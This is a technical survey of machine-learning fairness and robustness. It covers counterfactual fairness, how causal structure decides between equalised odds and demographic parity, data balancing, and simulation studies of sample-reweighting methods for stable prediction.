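Weights that depend only on the inputs cannot correct a predictor that relies on an effect of the outcome, such as a symptom of a disease. The analyst can do more when the training data record an attribute A that predictions should ignore, such as a patient's sex or the background of a photograph, by constraining how predictions vary with A. Some constraints proposed for fairness also guarantee stable performance under certain shifts, but which ones do so depends on what causes what in the data.

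### Counterfactual fairness and counterfactual invariance

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, base their definition of counterfactual fairness on a causal model, a set of equations that compute each recorded variable from its causes and from unrecorded background factors U. A predictor Ŷ is counterfactually fair if, for every person with inputs x and attribute a, and for every other value a′ of the attribute,

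P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

The subscript A←a′ means running the equations with A set to a′. Both sides condition on the person's actual data, so the formula compares the same person under two values of A.

One of their examples is a car insurer. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and tend to prefer red cars. Members of one racial group also tend to prefer red cars, but they are no more aggressive than other drivers and have no more accidents. Suppose that a driver's preference for red is X = A + U, where A is 1 for members of that group and 0 for everyone else, U measures aggression, and the risk of an accident equals U. For a driver with A = 1 and X = 3, computing the counterfactual takes three steps:

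1. Abduction: infer the background factors from the data. Here U = 3 − 1 = 2.
2. Action: replace A with the other value, 0.
3. Prediction: run the equations again with the same U. The driver's preference for red would have been X = 0 + 2 = 2.

A risk score of X − A is 2 in both worlds, so it is counterfactually fair. If half of all drivers belong to the group and U has variance 1, a regression of risk on X alone has a slope of 0.8, so this driver's score would have been 0.8 lower in the other group. A regression on both X and A recovers X − A. In this example, including race in the inputs therefore removes the unfairness that leaving it out creates.

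Kusner and colleagues also prove that a predictor is counterfactually fair if it uses only variables that the protected attribute A does not influence, directly or indirectly. This is the simplest way to meet the definition, but few variables may qualify when the attribute is sex or race.

*Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) applies the same idea to any attribute that should not matter, such as a film's genre when a model predicts star ratings from review text. Let X(a) be the input that would have occurred if the attribute had been a and everything not caused by the attribute had stayed the same. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant if, for all a and a′, f(X(a)) = f(X(a′)) with probability 1. *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (Fawkes and Evans, 2023) proves that, for functions of the inputs, this is equivalent to the definition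 by Kusner and colleagues.

Nobody can test invariance directly on ordinary data, because each record shows the input under only one value of the attribute. If someone reviewed a comedy, the data do not include the review they would have written of a romance. Replacing a comedy actor's name with that of a romantic lead changes only a little of what would have been different. For race, even the meaning of the counterfactual is unclear. Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, ask whether a Black defendant would have grown up in the same majority-Black neighbourhood had he been white. They find no established answer to such questions in the literature.

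### Which independence to look for

Veitch and colleagues show that an invariant predictor produces a pattern that can be checked in ordinary data. Such a predictor uses only X*, the part of the input that A does not influence. If X* is independent of A in the data, the predictions are too. Whether X* and A are independent depends on the causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects.

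In the anti-causal graph, the outcome Y causes the input. For example, a viewer's opinion of a film shapes the words of the review, and a disease shapes what an X-ray shows. Y affects X*, and A affects other parts of the input. A and Y may be correlated through confounding, for instance if fans of romantic comedies rate all films higher than horror fans do. Selection may also correlate them, for instance if a dataset includes only films with at least 100 reviews and only excellent horror films attract that many. In both cases, A and X* are connected only through Y. X* is therefore independent of A among cases with the same outcome, and an invariant predictor satisfies equalised odds.

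In the causal graph, the input causes the outcome. For example, the text of a product review influences whether readers vote it helpful (Y), and a model that predicts these votes should ignore whether the review is positive or negative (A). Suppose that the type of product influences both A and Y. The connections are then

X* → Y ← product type → A

In the causal graph, X* and A are both causes of Y. Sharing an effect does not make two causes correlated, so X* is independent of A, and an invariant predictor satisfies demographic parity.

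It does not satisfy equalised odds, as an invented example shows. Half of the reviews are positive and about books, and the other half are negative and about clothes. Half of each kind are well written. Readers vote 10% of the badly written clothing reviews helpful. Good writing and being about a book each add 40 percentage points to that share. Among the reviews voted helpful, 83% of the negative ones are well written, but only 64% of the positive ones are, because book reviews often get votes without good writing.

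Selecting reviews by their tone and votes changes the pattern in the causal graph by linking tone to votes and, through the votes, to X*. Among reviews with the same votes, the link between tone and X* disappears, so the pattern is again equalised odds. This case needs the further assumption, which Veitch and colleagues call a purely spurious association, that once X* and A are known, the rest of the input adds no information about Y.

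| Direction of causation | Reason why A and Y correlate | Pattern of an invariant predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome causes inputs | Confounding or selection | Equalised odds |
| Inputs cause outcome | Confounding | Demographic parity |
| Inputs cause outcome | Selection, purely spurious | Equalised odds |

An analyst can push a model towards the right pattern with a penalty during training, as Veitch and colleagues did with text classifiers. They point out that causal structure could also settle the choice between two fairness criteria that usually conflict, but they leave open whether choosing this way would be ethically sound.

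Choosing the wrong pattern can reduce accuracy. In the review example, predicting that well-written reviews get helpful votes is right 70% of the time. To satisfy equalised odds, a rule based only on the writing must ignore the writing, and its accuracy then falls to 50%.

The opposite mistake is to impose demographic parity where the outcome causes the input. Suppose half of the patients in a training set have pneumonia. 90% of those with pneumonia are women, and 90% of those without it are men. In both sexes, 80% of patients with pneumonia have a shadow on their X-ray, compared with 20% of those without it. The table shows the accuracy of three rules as the link between sex and pneumonia changes.

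| Rule | 90% of pneumonia patients are women (training) | 50% are women | 10% are women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnose all women and no men | 90% | 50% | 10% |
| Diagnose everyone with a shadow | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Best rule with demographic parity in training | 57% | 70% | 83% |

ERM chooses the first rule. The second satisfies equalised odds. The third satisfies demographic parity by diagnosing half of each sex, which includes about two thirds of the women with a shadow, all the men with a shadow and about a third of the men without one. Several rules with demographic parity reach 57% on the training data, and none does better. The third rule never diagnoses a woman without a shadow but sometimes diagnoses a man without one, so the constraint has introduced the influence of sex that it was intended to remove. The rule does well in the last column only because it underdiagnoses women, and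 most women there are healthy.

### When fairness guarantees stable performance

The constant 80% in the second row follows from a theorem by Makar and D'Amour (2022), in *Fairness and robustness in anti-causal prediction*. Let R_ay be a model's average loss among patients with attribute a and outcome y. Its overall risk is

R = Σ_y P(y) · [ P(A = 0 | y) · R_0y + P(A = 1 | y) · R_1y ]

In the anti-causal graph, a change in the correlation between sex and disease alters the weights P(a | y) but not the losses R_ay. Under equalised odds, R_0y equals R_1y, and since the two weights for each y add up to 1, changing them does not affect R. The theorem uses a stricter form of equalised odds that applies to the predicted probabilities as well as the final decisions.

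A predictor's risk can be equal across shifts but high. For example, diagnosing everyone satisfies equalised odds but is wrong about half of the patients in every column. Makar and D'Amour therefore also prove that, among predictors whose risk is the same under all these shifts, E[Y | X*] has the lowest risk and satisfies equalised odds. If the disease affects X*, this predictor violates demographic parity whenever sex and disease are correlated. Requiring equalised odds reduces accuracy on the training distribution, from 90% to 80% in the example, but it causes no further loss if the analyst already requires equal risk across shifts.

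These results require the overall frequency of the disease to stay the same. Learning such a predictor also requires every combination of sex and disease to occur in training. The second result also assumes that X* can be recovered from the image and that the disease affects the image only through X*. This fails if the attribute changes what the disease looks like. Makar and D'Amour give the example of electrocardiograms, in which heart conditions look very different in children and adults.

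Veitch and colleagues prove a related theorem that also covers the causal graph. It applies to all populations that share the graph and the overall frequency of the outcome but differ in the confounder or the selection. In each of these populations, the invariant predictor with the lowest training risk also has the lowest risk of all invariant predictors. For the causal graph, the theorem requires the association to be purely spurious. If the association comes from confounding, the confounder must also shift the expected outcome by the same amount for every value of X*. Otherwise, X* could relate differently to the outcome in each population.

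The invariant predictor is not necessarily the best one overall. For example, enthusiastic reviewers may write longer reviews, and readers in every population may find longer reviews more helpful. An invariant predictor must ignore length because enthusiasm influences it, even though using length would always improve the prediction. Veitch and colleagues prove that the invariant predictor has the lowest worst-case risk if the association is purely spurious and every value of the attribute occurs with more than one outcome.

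### Changing base rates and biased samples

Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, study what happens to fairness itself when outcomes become more or less common in one group than in another. They assume that P(X | Y, A) stays the same, so the error rates within each group do too, and equalised odds survives. Demographic parity generally does not, because a group's approval rate is

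approval rate = π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR

where π is the share of applicants who would repay, TPR is the approval rate among them, and FPR is the approval rate among those who would default.

Lender 2 in the earlier loan example approved 50 of 100 applicants in each group. In group 0, π was 60%, TPR 80% and FPR 5%. If π falls to 40%, the group's approval rate drops to 35%. Group 1's approval rate stays at 50%, because the lender approves half of those who would repay and half of those who would not. Asiaee and Aryan prove that a classifier that is better than chance in both groups can keep demographic parity only if the changes in π in the two groups are in one exact ratio. Lender 1, which satisfied equalised odds, still does so after the change.

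Fixed error rates also let a lender adjust a model without new outcome data. If an approval rate of 50% falls to 35% while TPR and FPR stay at 80% and 5%, π must have fallen to 40%. Asiaee and Aryan estimate changes in π from unlabelled data and reset each group's threshold to restore demographic parity. This assumes that P(X | Y, A) stays fixed, which is doubtful for loans. If a recession lowers incomes, the applicants who would repay may have different incomes from those who would have repaid before it. P(X | Y, A) then changes, and equalised odds may fail too.

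Anthis and Veitch ask when a counterfactually fair predictor is also the most accurate one in a population without the bias of the training data. They consider three kinds of bias and prove that, under their assumptions, counterfactual fairness is equivalent to a different group criterion in each:

- With measurement error, it is equivalent to demographic parity. For example, race may affect whether the police record a crime but not whether someone commits it.
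- With selection on the outcome, it is equivalent to equalised odds. For example, a dataset may contain only people who had laboratory tests, which are more common among the sick and the well-off.
- With selection on the predictors, it is equivalent to calibration, which requires the outcome to be equally frequent in both groups among people with the same prediction. For example, a bank may have records only of people who chose it because of their finances and their group.

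Anthis and Veitch's theorem on accuracy covers the two kinds of selection. For selection on the outcome, the outcome must also be as frequent in the training data as in the unbiased population. The theorem does not cover measurement error, because the recorded outcomes are then wrong. To check the theory, they added a simulated attribute and each kind of bias to the Adult dataset, a standard collection of income records.

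| Bias | Ordinary predictor, biased data | Fair predictor, biased data | Ordinary predictor, unbiased data | Fair predictor, unbiased data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | 82.8% | 77.0% | 80.3% | 82.0% |
| Selection on outcome | 87.7% | 86.1% | 85.7% | 86.6% |
| Selection on predictors | 86.6% | 86.6% | 87.0% | 87.0% |

The fair predictor gains at most 1.7 percentage points on the unbiased data. It gains nothing under selection on the predictors, because this selection leaves the relation between inputs and outcome unchanged and ordinary training already learns it. With measurement error, a predictor trained on unbiased data reaches 86.7%, so the fair predictor recovers only about a quarter of the loss.

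All three equivalences assume that the association between attribute and outcome is purely spurious. This excludes cases in which discrimination changes the outcome itself. If employers reject applicants because of their race and those applicants then default on loans, race has affected repayment, and correcting for a biased sample will not make the groups equal.

Unequal error rates can be hard to interpret. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, show that even the best possible predictor usually performs differently across groups. Suppose some patients have a clear test result and a 5% risk of disease, while others have an ambiguous result and a 50% risk. If 20% of one group and 60% of another have ambiguous results, the best predictor is wrong about 14% of the first group and 32% of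 the second, although it uses the correct risk for everyone.

Only one of the causal structures without selection that Pfohl and colleagues examine implies equalised odds. In that structure, the outcome causes the inputs in the same way in every group, and the groups can differ only in how common the outcome is. The model must also not use group membership. If selection into the data depends on the outcome together with the inputs or the group, a model can be calibrated in every group on the recorded data but not in the population.

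### The dispute over demographic parity

In *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) argue that counterfactual fairness adds little to the simpler criterion of demographic parity. First, a counterfactually fair predictor relies on background factors that are independent of the protected attribute, so its predictions are independent of the attribute too. Second, one can trivially make any predictor with demographic parity counterfactually fair by treating its prediction as the estimate of the background factors and outputting that estimate. Changing the attribute while holding this estimate fixed then has no effect on the output.

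Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, replies that the first part holds only in a special case, because a fair predictor may use variables that correlate with the attribute without being caused by it. For example, if drivers of one race live where roads are icier, but not because of their race, the insurer may use the weather. Average predicted risk will then differ between the groups.

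Silva, who is also one of the authors of the original definition, rejects the second part altogether. Calling a number a background factor does not make it a cause of anything. Silva's counterexample has an input X that follows a bell curve in each group, with mean μ_A and standard deviation σ_A. The predictor

Ŷ = (X − μ_A) / σ_A

has the same distribution in both groups and so satisfies demographic parity. Let ρ be the correlation between the value of X a person would have in group 0 and the value they would have in group 1. Someone in group 0 who is one standard deviation above the mean gets a prediction of 1. In group 1, their prediction would have averaged ρ, with a variance of 1 − ρ². Only ρ = 1 makes the two predictions equal for everyone. No data can determine ρ, because nobody appears in both groups, and even a randomised experiment would not help.

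Silva is right that demographic parity implies counterfactual fairness only under strong causal assumptions, such as that the attribute shifts everyone's X by the same amount, as in the insurance example. Rosenblatt and Witter acknowledge that the implication can fail for a fixed causal model, and their construction depends on being free to choose the model. But their argument does identify a practical problem. In the simple case where both sides agree that counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity, data can show that a predictor violates counterfactual fairness but not that it satisfies it.

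*Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) gives a qualified version of the equivalence. In its causal model, counterfactual fairness is the same as demographic parity among people with the same latent context, an unrecorded variable that the model computes from the inputs and the attribute. The counterfactual also redraws chance events, such as whether a noisy neighbour disturbed someone's homework. Standard methods for demographic parity can therefore be used, but the equivalence depends on the causal model and on redrawing chance events.

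Fawkes and Evans prove that, in general, no set of independences limits how often changing a person's attribute would change their prediction. Suppose that a lender approves 50% of applicants in each of two groups. The lender might approve half of the applicants whichever group they belonged to and reject the other half either way, so that membership affects nobody's outcome. Alternatively, half might be approved only if they belonged to group 0 and the rest only if they belonged to group 1, so that membership affects everyone's outcome. The approval records could be identical in both cases.

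They also prove that in almost every causal model whose variables are all discrete, an invariant predictor can use only variables the attribute does not influence. If the attribute influences every input, the predictor must be constant. "Almost every" means that the exceptions have zero volume in the space of possible models. The insurer's score X − A is not a counterexample because its variables are continuous, but it too depends on an exact relation between the attribute and the input.

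The equivalences of Anthis and Veitch avoid this problem by assuming faithfulness, which means that effects never cancel out exactly. This assumption is hard to defend for a predictor trained to satisfy an independence condition because, as Silva notes, choosing coefficients to achieve demographic parity can amount to making the attribute's effects cancel. The problem matters less for performance under distribution shift, however, because Makar and D'Amour's theorem on equal risk needs only equalised odds. The theorem holds even if the predictor treats some individuals differently because of their attribute.

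### When balancing the data fails

A simpler alternative to a penalty is to balance the data by attribute and label. Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, analyse weights of the form

w = P(Y) · P(A) / P(Y, A)

which make A independent of Y in the weighted data. In the pneumonia example, men with pneumonia and women without it get a weight of 5 and everyone else gets 0.56. Sex then no longer predicts the disease, and the most accurate rule is to diagnose patients with a shadow.

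Schrouff and colleagues prove that balancing produces a predictor that is optimal and has the same risk however the correlation between the attribute A and the outcome Y changes, if two conditions hold. First, among cases with the same A, the parts of the input that A influences are unrelated to Y and X*. Second, among cases with the same Y, X* is independent of A. Anti-causal tasks with a purely spurious association generally meet both conditions, but most causal tasks fail the second.

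The experiments tested four causal structures by training models on balanced data and testing them on data without the spurious correlation. Three tasks were to tell whether a handwritten digit was above or below 5, and the fourth was to predict whether an Amazon review was helpful.

| Task | Causal structure | Accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits with coloured noise | Outcome causes inputs, purely spurious association | 88% | 84% |
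| Amazon reviews with altered common words | Inputs cause outcome | 58% | 40% |
| Digits with coloured noise and a green cross | A second factor also correlates with the outcome | 65% | 56% |
| Digits with noise whose colour depends on both the digit and the attribute | Outcome and attribute jointly affect a feature | 67% | 0% |

Without balancing, the first task had an accuracy of 72% and a worst-group accuracy of 38%, so balancing worked well where the theory predicts it would. Balancing could not work in the last task because one colour appeared only when the digit class and the attribute were both 0, so colour still predicted the digit after the class and attribute had become independent.

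Balancing can also interfere with a penalty that would have worked alone. Schrouff and colleagues prove that making A and Y independent is not, in general, the same as removing the causal path between them, because the weights can create new correlations. In the invented review example, balancing by tone and votes changes the share of well-written reviews from 50% to 40% among positive reviews and from 50% to 60% among negative ones. X* now correlates with A, so a penalty for violating demographic parity discourages the model from using the quality of the writing. In the experiment with Amazon reviews, this penalty made accuracy nearly constant across test populations when the training data were unbalanced, but at medium strengths it made accuracy less stable when the training data were balanced.

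An analyst who does not know the graph may have to guess it from such failures. Schrouff and colleagues tried this with CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which about half of the women but only 7% of the men are blond. Balancing the data raised worst-group accuracy at recognising blond hair from 31% to 67%, and first training the model on ImageNet raised it to 73%. Penalising violations of equalised odds on the unbalanced data reduced it to 15%. They take this as a sign of another confounder, although they found no other recorded attribute that correlated strongly with hair colour in the balanced data.

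## Simulations of reweighting with limited data

Most proofs about reweighting assume unlimited data and nearly perfect weights. A simulation can test reweighting on a thousand examples, with the weights an algorithm actually finds. The researcher also knows the true coefficients, so they can measure the error in the estimated coefficients as well as in the predictions.

Reweighting can reduce coefficient error while increasing prediction error. *Sample Weight Averaging for Stable Prediction* reports a simulation with 2,000 examples in which decorrelated weighting regression (DWR) had a total coefficient error of 0.69, compared with 0.82 for ordinary regression. But its average prediction error across test environments was 0.46, compared with 0.39 for ordinary regression. One possible reason is that the stable inputs had correlations of 0.9 with one another. If two such inputs have variance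 1, coefficient errors of +0.3 and −0.3 nearly cancel and add only 0.018 to the squared prediction error. Errors of +0.2 and +0.2 add 0.152, even though they are smaller in total.

### Selection with yes-or-no inputs

In 2018 Kuang and colleagues simulated datasets of 1,000, 2,000 or 4,000 examples with 20, 40 or 80 binary inputs, 40% of them stable. The stable inputs (S) and the remaining inputs (V) were independent, or S caused V, or V caused S. The outcome depended on some stable inputs individually and on others in pairs, so a plain logistic regression was misspecified. They compared logistic regression on the raw inputs and on inputs compressed by a neural network, each with and without balancing weights.

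The simulations created environments by selecting examples. In one series of experiments, an example entered the data with probability r if V equalled the outcome and with probability 1 − r otherwise. The training data had an r of 0.65, 0.75 or 0.85, and the test data had various other values.

This kind of selection breaks the method's assumption, but the weighted models still had more stable errors than the unweighted ones. Kuang and colleagues explain that S largely determines the outcome, so controlling for S removes much of the association between V and the outcome.

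Reweighting removes more of the association between V and the outcome when the outcome is more predictable. Suppose that a single input S matches the outcome with probability a, that V is a coin flip, and that r is 0.85. In the selected data, a positive outcome is 70 percentage points more common when V = 1 than when V = 0. Weights that make S and V independent reduce this gap to 5 points if a is 99%, but only to 54 points if a is 80%. The simulated outcome depended steeply on S, which favours the method.

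In another series of simulations, selection depended on whether V equalled a signed sum of six stable inputs, so the assumption held. The methods ranked in the same order. The weighted models were more stable than the unweighted ones, and the weighted model with compressed inputs did best.

With 2,000 examples and 20 inputs, increasing the emphasis on balance at first reduced both the average error and its spread across environments. Further increases kept reducing the spread but slowly raised the average error. Kuang and colleagues chose the settings that minimised the average error plus five times the spread, on validation sets they made by resampling the training data. An analyst who cares less about stability would choose less balancing.

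### Correlated continuous inputs

Shen and colleagues tested their sample reweighted decorrelation operator (SRDO), which weights real rows by how much they resemble rows from a copy of the data with each column's values shuffled. They simulated five correlated pairs of normally distributed inputs, trained each model at one correlation and tested it at many others. The table gives the sum of the absolute errors in the coefficients and the average prediction error. Noise alone produces a prediction error of about 1.

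| Correlation in training | Examples | Coefficient error, ordinary regression | Coefficient error, SRDO | Prediction error, ordinary regression | Prediction error, SRDO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 1.53 | 1.40 | 1.17 | 1.14 |
| 0.7 | 1,000 | 1.90 | 1.76 | 1.26 | 1.13 |
| 0.9 | 1,000 | 2.96 | 2.54 | 1.48 | 1.23 |
| 0.9 | 500 | 3.24 | 3.42 | 1.38 | 1.39 |
| 0.9 | 2,000 | 3.18 | 2.81 | 1.61 | 1.38 |
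| 0.9 | 10,000 | 3.17 | 2.76 | 1.57 | 1.27 |

SRDO helped more when the training correlation was stronger, but with 500 examples it did no better than ordinary regression. All methods predicted about equally well when the training and test correlations were equally strong. The lasso and three related methods performed much like ordinary regression, partly because every input mattered, so dropping some could not help.

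The source of SRDO's advantage is unclear. To make the linear model slightly wrong, Shen and colleagues added a term b(X) = Xv to the outcome, where v is the direction in which the inputs vary least. Their bound on the coefficient error is worst in that direction. But Xv is a linear function of the inputs, so ordinary regression and weighted regression with any weights that don't depend on the noise would both estimate β + v instead of β. Reweighting could not bring the estimates closer to β on average. The published differences must therefore come from something other than the printed formula, perhaps a scaling or a detail of the code.

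### Effective sample size

The usual measure of the precision lost to uneven weights is the effective sample size,

n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw²

which is the number of equally weighted examples that would give roughly the same precision. If half of the examples have weight 1 and the rest have weight 0, n_eff is n/2.

The loss is easy to calculate for a single unstable input. Let t(S) be a function of the stable inputs that is 0 or 1 equally often, and let V be a 0/1 input that matches t(S) with probability q. The two matching combinations each have probability q/2, and the two mismatched ones each have probability (1 − q)/2. To give all four the same total weight, each matching example needs weight 1/(2q) and each mismatched one 1/(2(1 − q)). The average weight is 1, and the average squared weight is

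q · 1/(4q²) + (1 − q) · 1/(4(1 − q)²) = 1/(4q(1 − q))

The effective sample size is therefore a fraction 4q(1 − q) of the original. With 1,000 examples, it is 840 when q is 0.7, 360 when q is 0.9 and 40 when q is 0.99. In the last case, about ten mismatched examples carry half the total weight.

A model trained without weights relies most on V when V matches t(S) almost perfectly, so its predictions degrade most if the match breaks down. Reweighting is most useful in this case, but it also leaves the least effective data. With several such pairs, the remaining fractions multiply. For five independent pairs with q = 0.9, the remaining fraction is 0.36⁵, or 0.6%, so 10,000 examples are equivalent to about 60.

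*Stable Learning via Sparse Variable Independence* (Yu, Cui and colleagues, 2022) measured the loss in a simulation where the stable inputs had pairwise correlations of 0.9. The outcome was a linear function of the stable inputs plus the product of three of them, which the fitted linear model left out. One unstable input, V, was correlated with the outcome because of selection. At the selection strength used for training, 2.5, an example whose V was one unit away from the noise-free outcome had a 1% chance of entering the data. Across the test environments, the correlation between V and the outcome ranged from strong in the same direction as in training to equally strong in the opposite direction.

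The table shows the average error across test environments, with the error in the worst environment in brackets. Sparse variable independence (SVI) is the paper's proposed method, and "selection only" is SVI's variable selection without weights.

| Method | 1,000 examples | 1,500 examples | 2,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 0.44 (0.57) | 0.41 (0.53) | 0.43 (0.55) |
| DWR | 0.59 (0.68) | 0.57 (0.67) | 0.42 (0.48) |
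| SRDO | 0.60 (0.70) | 0.61 (0.69) | 0.43 (0.50) |
| Selection only | 0.50 (0.69) | 0.44 (0.58) | 0.47 (0.64) |
| SVI | 0.36 (0.42) | 0.37 (0.43) | 0.36 (0.38) |

With 1,000 examples, DWR and SRDO had errors that varied less between environments than ordinary regression's, but their average errors were higher than ordinary regression's error in its worst environment. They matched its average error and improved on its worst-environment error only with 2,000 examples. DWR's effective sample size fell to as little as a tenth of the actual number of examples.

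Kuang and colleagues had reported the opposite in 2018, finding that their method's advantage was greatest when there were few examples relative to the number of inputs. The designs of the simulations may explain the difference. In the 2018 simulations, the stable inputs were independent or only weakly correlated, so the weights had little correlation to remove among them. In the later simulation, the weights also had to remove correlations of 0.9 among the stable inputs, even though removing these does nothing to protect against V.

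### Leaving harmless correlations alone

Making stable inputs independent of each other is unnecessary and can waste much of the data, as an invented example shows. Suppose two stable inputs agree 99% of the time, and an unstable input V agrees with one of them 90% of the time. Making all three independent reduces the effective sample size to 1.4% of the original, or 143 out of 10,000 examples. Making only V independent of the stable pair keeps 36%, or 3,600. However, the analyst doesn't know which inputs are stable.

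*Stable Learning via Differentiated Variable Decorrelation* (2020) uses unlabelled data from several environments to decide which correlations to keep. It groups inputs whose correlations with one another remain similar across environments, then finds weights that remove only the correlations between groups. For instance, if two blood measurements rise and fall together at every hospital, their correlation can stay. The paper reports better coefficient estimates and more stable predictions on simulated and real data. But the method cannot work from a single mixture of data, and a correlation that was constant in all the recorded environments may still change in a new one.

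SVI does not need several environments, but it uses the outcome to choose the weights. It repeats two steps:

1. Find weights that reduce the correlations between inputs, as DWR does.
2. Fit a model to the weighted data with a penalty on the number of inputs it uses. This gives each input i a score μ_i between 0 and 1, which serves as the probability that the input is stable.

In the next round, the algorithm multiplies the covariance of inputs i and j by 1 − μ_i·μ_j before squaring it and adding it to the loss. If both inputs have scores near 1, their correlation adds little to the loss, so the weights can leave it in place. After the last round, the analyst trains a new model on only the inputs with high scores.

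Yu and colleagues support the selection step with a theorem showing that the lasso can pick out the stable inputs even if V is still somewhat correlated with them. For example, if two uncorrelated stable inputs with variance 1 both have positive coefficients, V's covariance with each must be below 0.5. Weights that reduce it from 0.6 to 0.4 are then enough, and the probability of a wrong selection falls exponentially as the sample grows. However, the proof assumes that the omitted nonlinear term is uncorrelated with both S and V. In that case ordinary regression already gives V a coefficient of zero in a large sample, so the theorem does not cover the bias that reweighting is meant to remove.

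In the simulation with 1,000 examples, SVI reduced the average error by about 18% compared with ordinary regression. Selecting variables without weighting increased the error, so the gain came from combining the two. A single round of weighting and selection had an error of 0.37, compared with 0.36 for the full procedure, so repeating the steps helped little there.

Results differed when a neural network with 100 hidden units generated the outcome and a network with 10 hidden units predicted it. With 25,000 examples and a training strength of 2.0, the average error was 0.25 for the unweighted network and 0.23 or 0.24 with SRDO. Selection alone reduced the error to 0.18, and selection after SRDO weighting reduced it to 0.13. This nonlinear version of SVI did not repeat the weighting and selection steps, because there is no simple way to use the scores in SRDO's shuffling.

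Using the outcome risks circularity. V predicts the outcome in the training data, so the first round may give it a high score. If V and a stable input both score 0.9, the multiplier is 0.19, and after squaring, their correlation counts for less than 4% of what it did before. Reweighting then puts little emphasis on removing it. This may be why SVI did badly in one of the simulations in *Sample Weight Averaging for Stable Prediction*, where the unstable inputs were also strongly correlated with one another. With 1,000 examples, its average error was 0.71, compared with 0.60 for ordinary regression. With 2,000 examples, SVI again had the lower error, at 0.46 compared with 0.60.

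### Averaging several sets of weights

The 2025 paper's own method, SAWA, needs neither several environments nor the outcome. It runs a weighting algorithm from ten random starting points and averages each example's ten weights. The runs can be done in parallel, whereas SVI's rounds must be done in sequence.

If the weighted mean of each input is fixed at zero, the weighted covariances are linear in the weights. The average of any two sets of weights that make these covariances zero therefore also makes them zero.

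Averaging reduces the part of the error that differs between runs. If each run's error has variance v and the errors of any two runs have correlation c, the variance of an average over K runs is

v · (1/K + c·(K − 1)/K)

With ten runs, this is 10% of v if the errors are unrelated and 55% if c is 0.5. Averaging also makes the weights more even. If each run's weights leave an effective sample of 20%, and their deviations from 1 have a correlation of 0.5 between runs, the averaged weights leave 31%. Averaging does not correct an error that all runs share, for example because they use the same small dataset. In the paper's simulations, using more than ten runs improved the results little further.

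The next table gives average errors in three kinds of simulation. "Unweighted" means ordinary regression in the linear simulations and a plain neural network in the nonlinear one.

| Simulation | Examples | Unweighted | One set of weights | Ten sets averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DWR, linear, stable inputs strongly correlated | 1,000 | 0.393 | 0.600 | 0.507 |
| DWR, linear, stable inputs strongly correlated | 2,000 | 0.388 | 0.464 | 0.407 |
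| DWR, linear, stable inputs strongly correlated | 15,000 | 0.382 | 0.391 | 0.375 |
| SRDO, linear, stable and unstable inputs both correlated | 1,000 | 0.602 | 0.488 | 0.465 |
| SRDO, nonlinear | 15,000 | 0.221 | 0.244 | 0.163 |
| SRDO, nonlinear | 25,000 | 0.249 | 0.231 | 0.151 |

Averaging the weights reduced the average error in every setting. In the nonlinear simulation, SRDO was roughly equal to the plain network before averaging and clearly better afterwards. Even with averaged weights, DWR beat ordinary regression in the first simulation only with 15,000 examples, and then by 2%.

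Two forms of averaging that need less computation worked less well. A moving average of the weights during a single run was almost identical to the original weights. Averaging the regression coefficients from several runs helped more, but not as much as averaging the weights across runs.

### Weights for a known target

Two papers from 2026 study the variance of weights in the older problem of adapting a model to a known target, the population in which it will be used. Both require a sample of inputs, though not outcomes, from that population, so their results do not transfer directly to stable learning.

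*Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (Zhang, Xie and Zhang, 2026) raises each importance weight to a power λ between 0 and 1, where 0 gives ordinary regression and 1 gives the full correction. In the example with a single unstable input and q = 0.99, full weights give an effective sample of 4%, and V matches t(S) in 50% of the weighted data. A power of 1/2 increases the effective sample to 60%, but V still matches t(S) in 91% of the weighted data.

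Zhang and colleagues fit a model for each of several powers and average the models instead of choosing one power. They choose each model's share of the average by estimating the error on the target population. In simulations with 50 to 200 training examples, the linear model left out cubic terms and an interaction. Ordinary regression was competitive when examples were few and the outcome was noisy. Stronger weighting became more worthwhile as the noise fell, and the averaged model stayed competitive throughout. When the linear model was correct, ordinary regression's share of the average grew with the sample size.

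This supports the view that weighting does more good than harm only if the model is wrong and the data are plentiful or clean enough. But Zhang and colleagues need the target inputs to choose the shares. Without those inputs, an analyst has to guess how much correction future data will require.

In *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift*, Jiao, Kang and colleagues (2026) compress the inputs into a few features that retain the information about the outcome, then compute weights from those features alone. This keeps irrelevant inputs from adding variation to the weights. For example, if the target hospital uses a different brand of scanner and the brand is unrelated to the disease, weights computed from the raw inputs change, but weights computed from the features need not.

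Under their assumptions, the bound on the excess error shrinks like n^(−β/(2β+d)) instead of n^(−β/(2β+p)), where p is the number of inputs, d is the number of features and β measures the smoothness of the functions. With β = 2, p = 20, d = 2 and 10,000 examples, the bound is about 0.05 instead of 0.46, ignoring constants. The method had the highest average accuracy of four variants across six simulated and real datasets. For stable learning, however, a compression that keeps the stable information and drops V would already solve the problem, and the training data alone may not be enough to find it.

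### What the designs take for granted

The simulations in *Sample Weight Averaging for Stable Prediction* and the SVI paper deliberately include misspecification, because reweighting would otherwise have little to correct. They therefore cannot show how often real models are wrong in a way that makes V a useful proxy. The nonlinear simulation is especially artificial, because the fitted network is ten times smaller than the one that generated the data, and analysts who suspect that their network is too small can usually train a larger one.

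Every stable variable is also recorded in the simulations. In most of them, the relation between S and the outcome stays the same across environments, and only the relation between V and S differs. This pattern does not hold for a hospital whose patients, equipment and definition of the disease all change in the same year.

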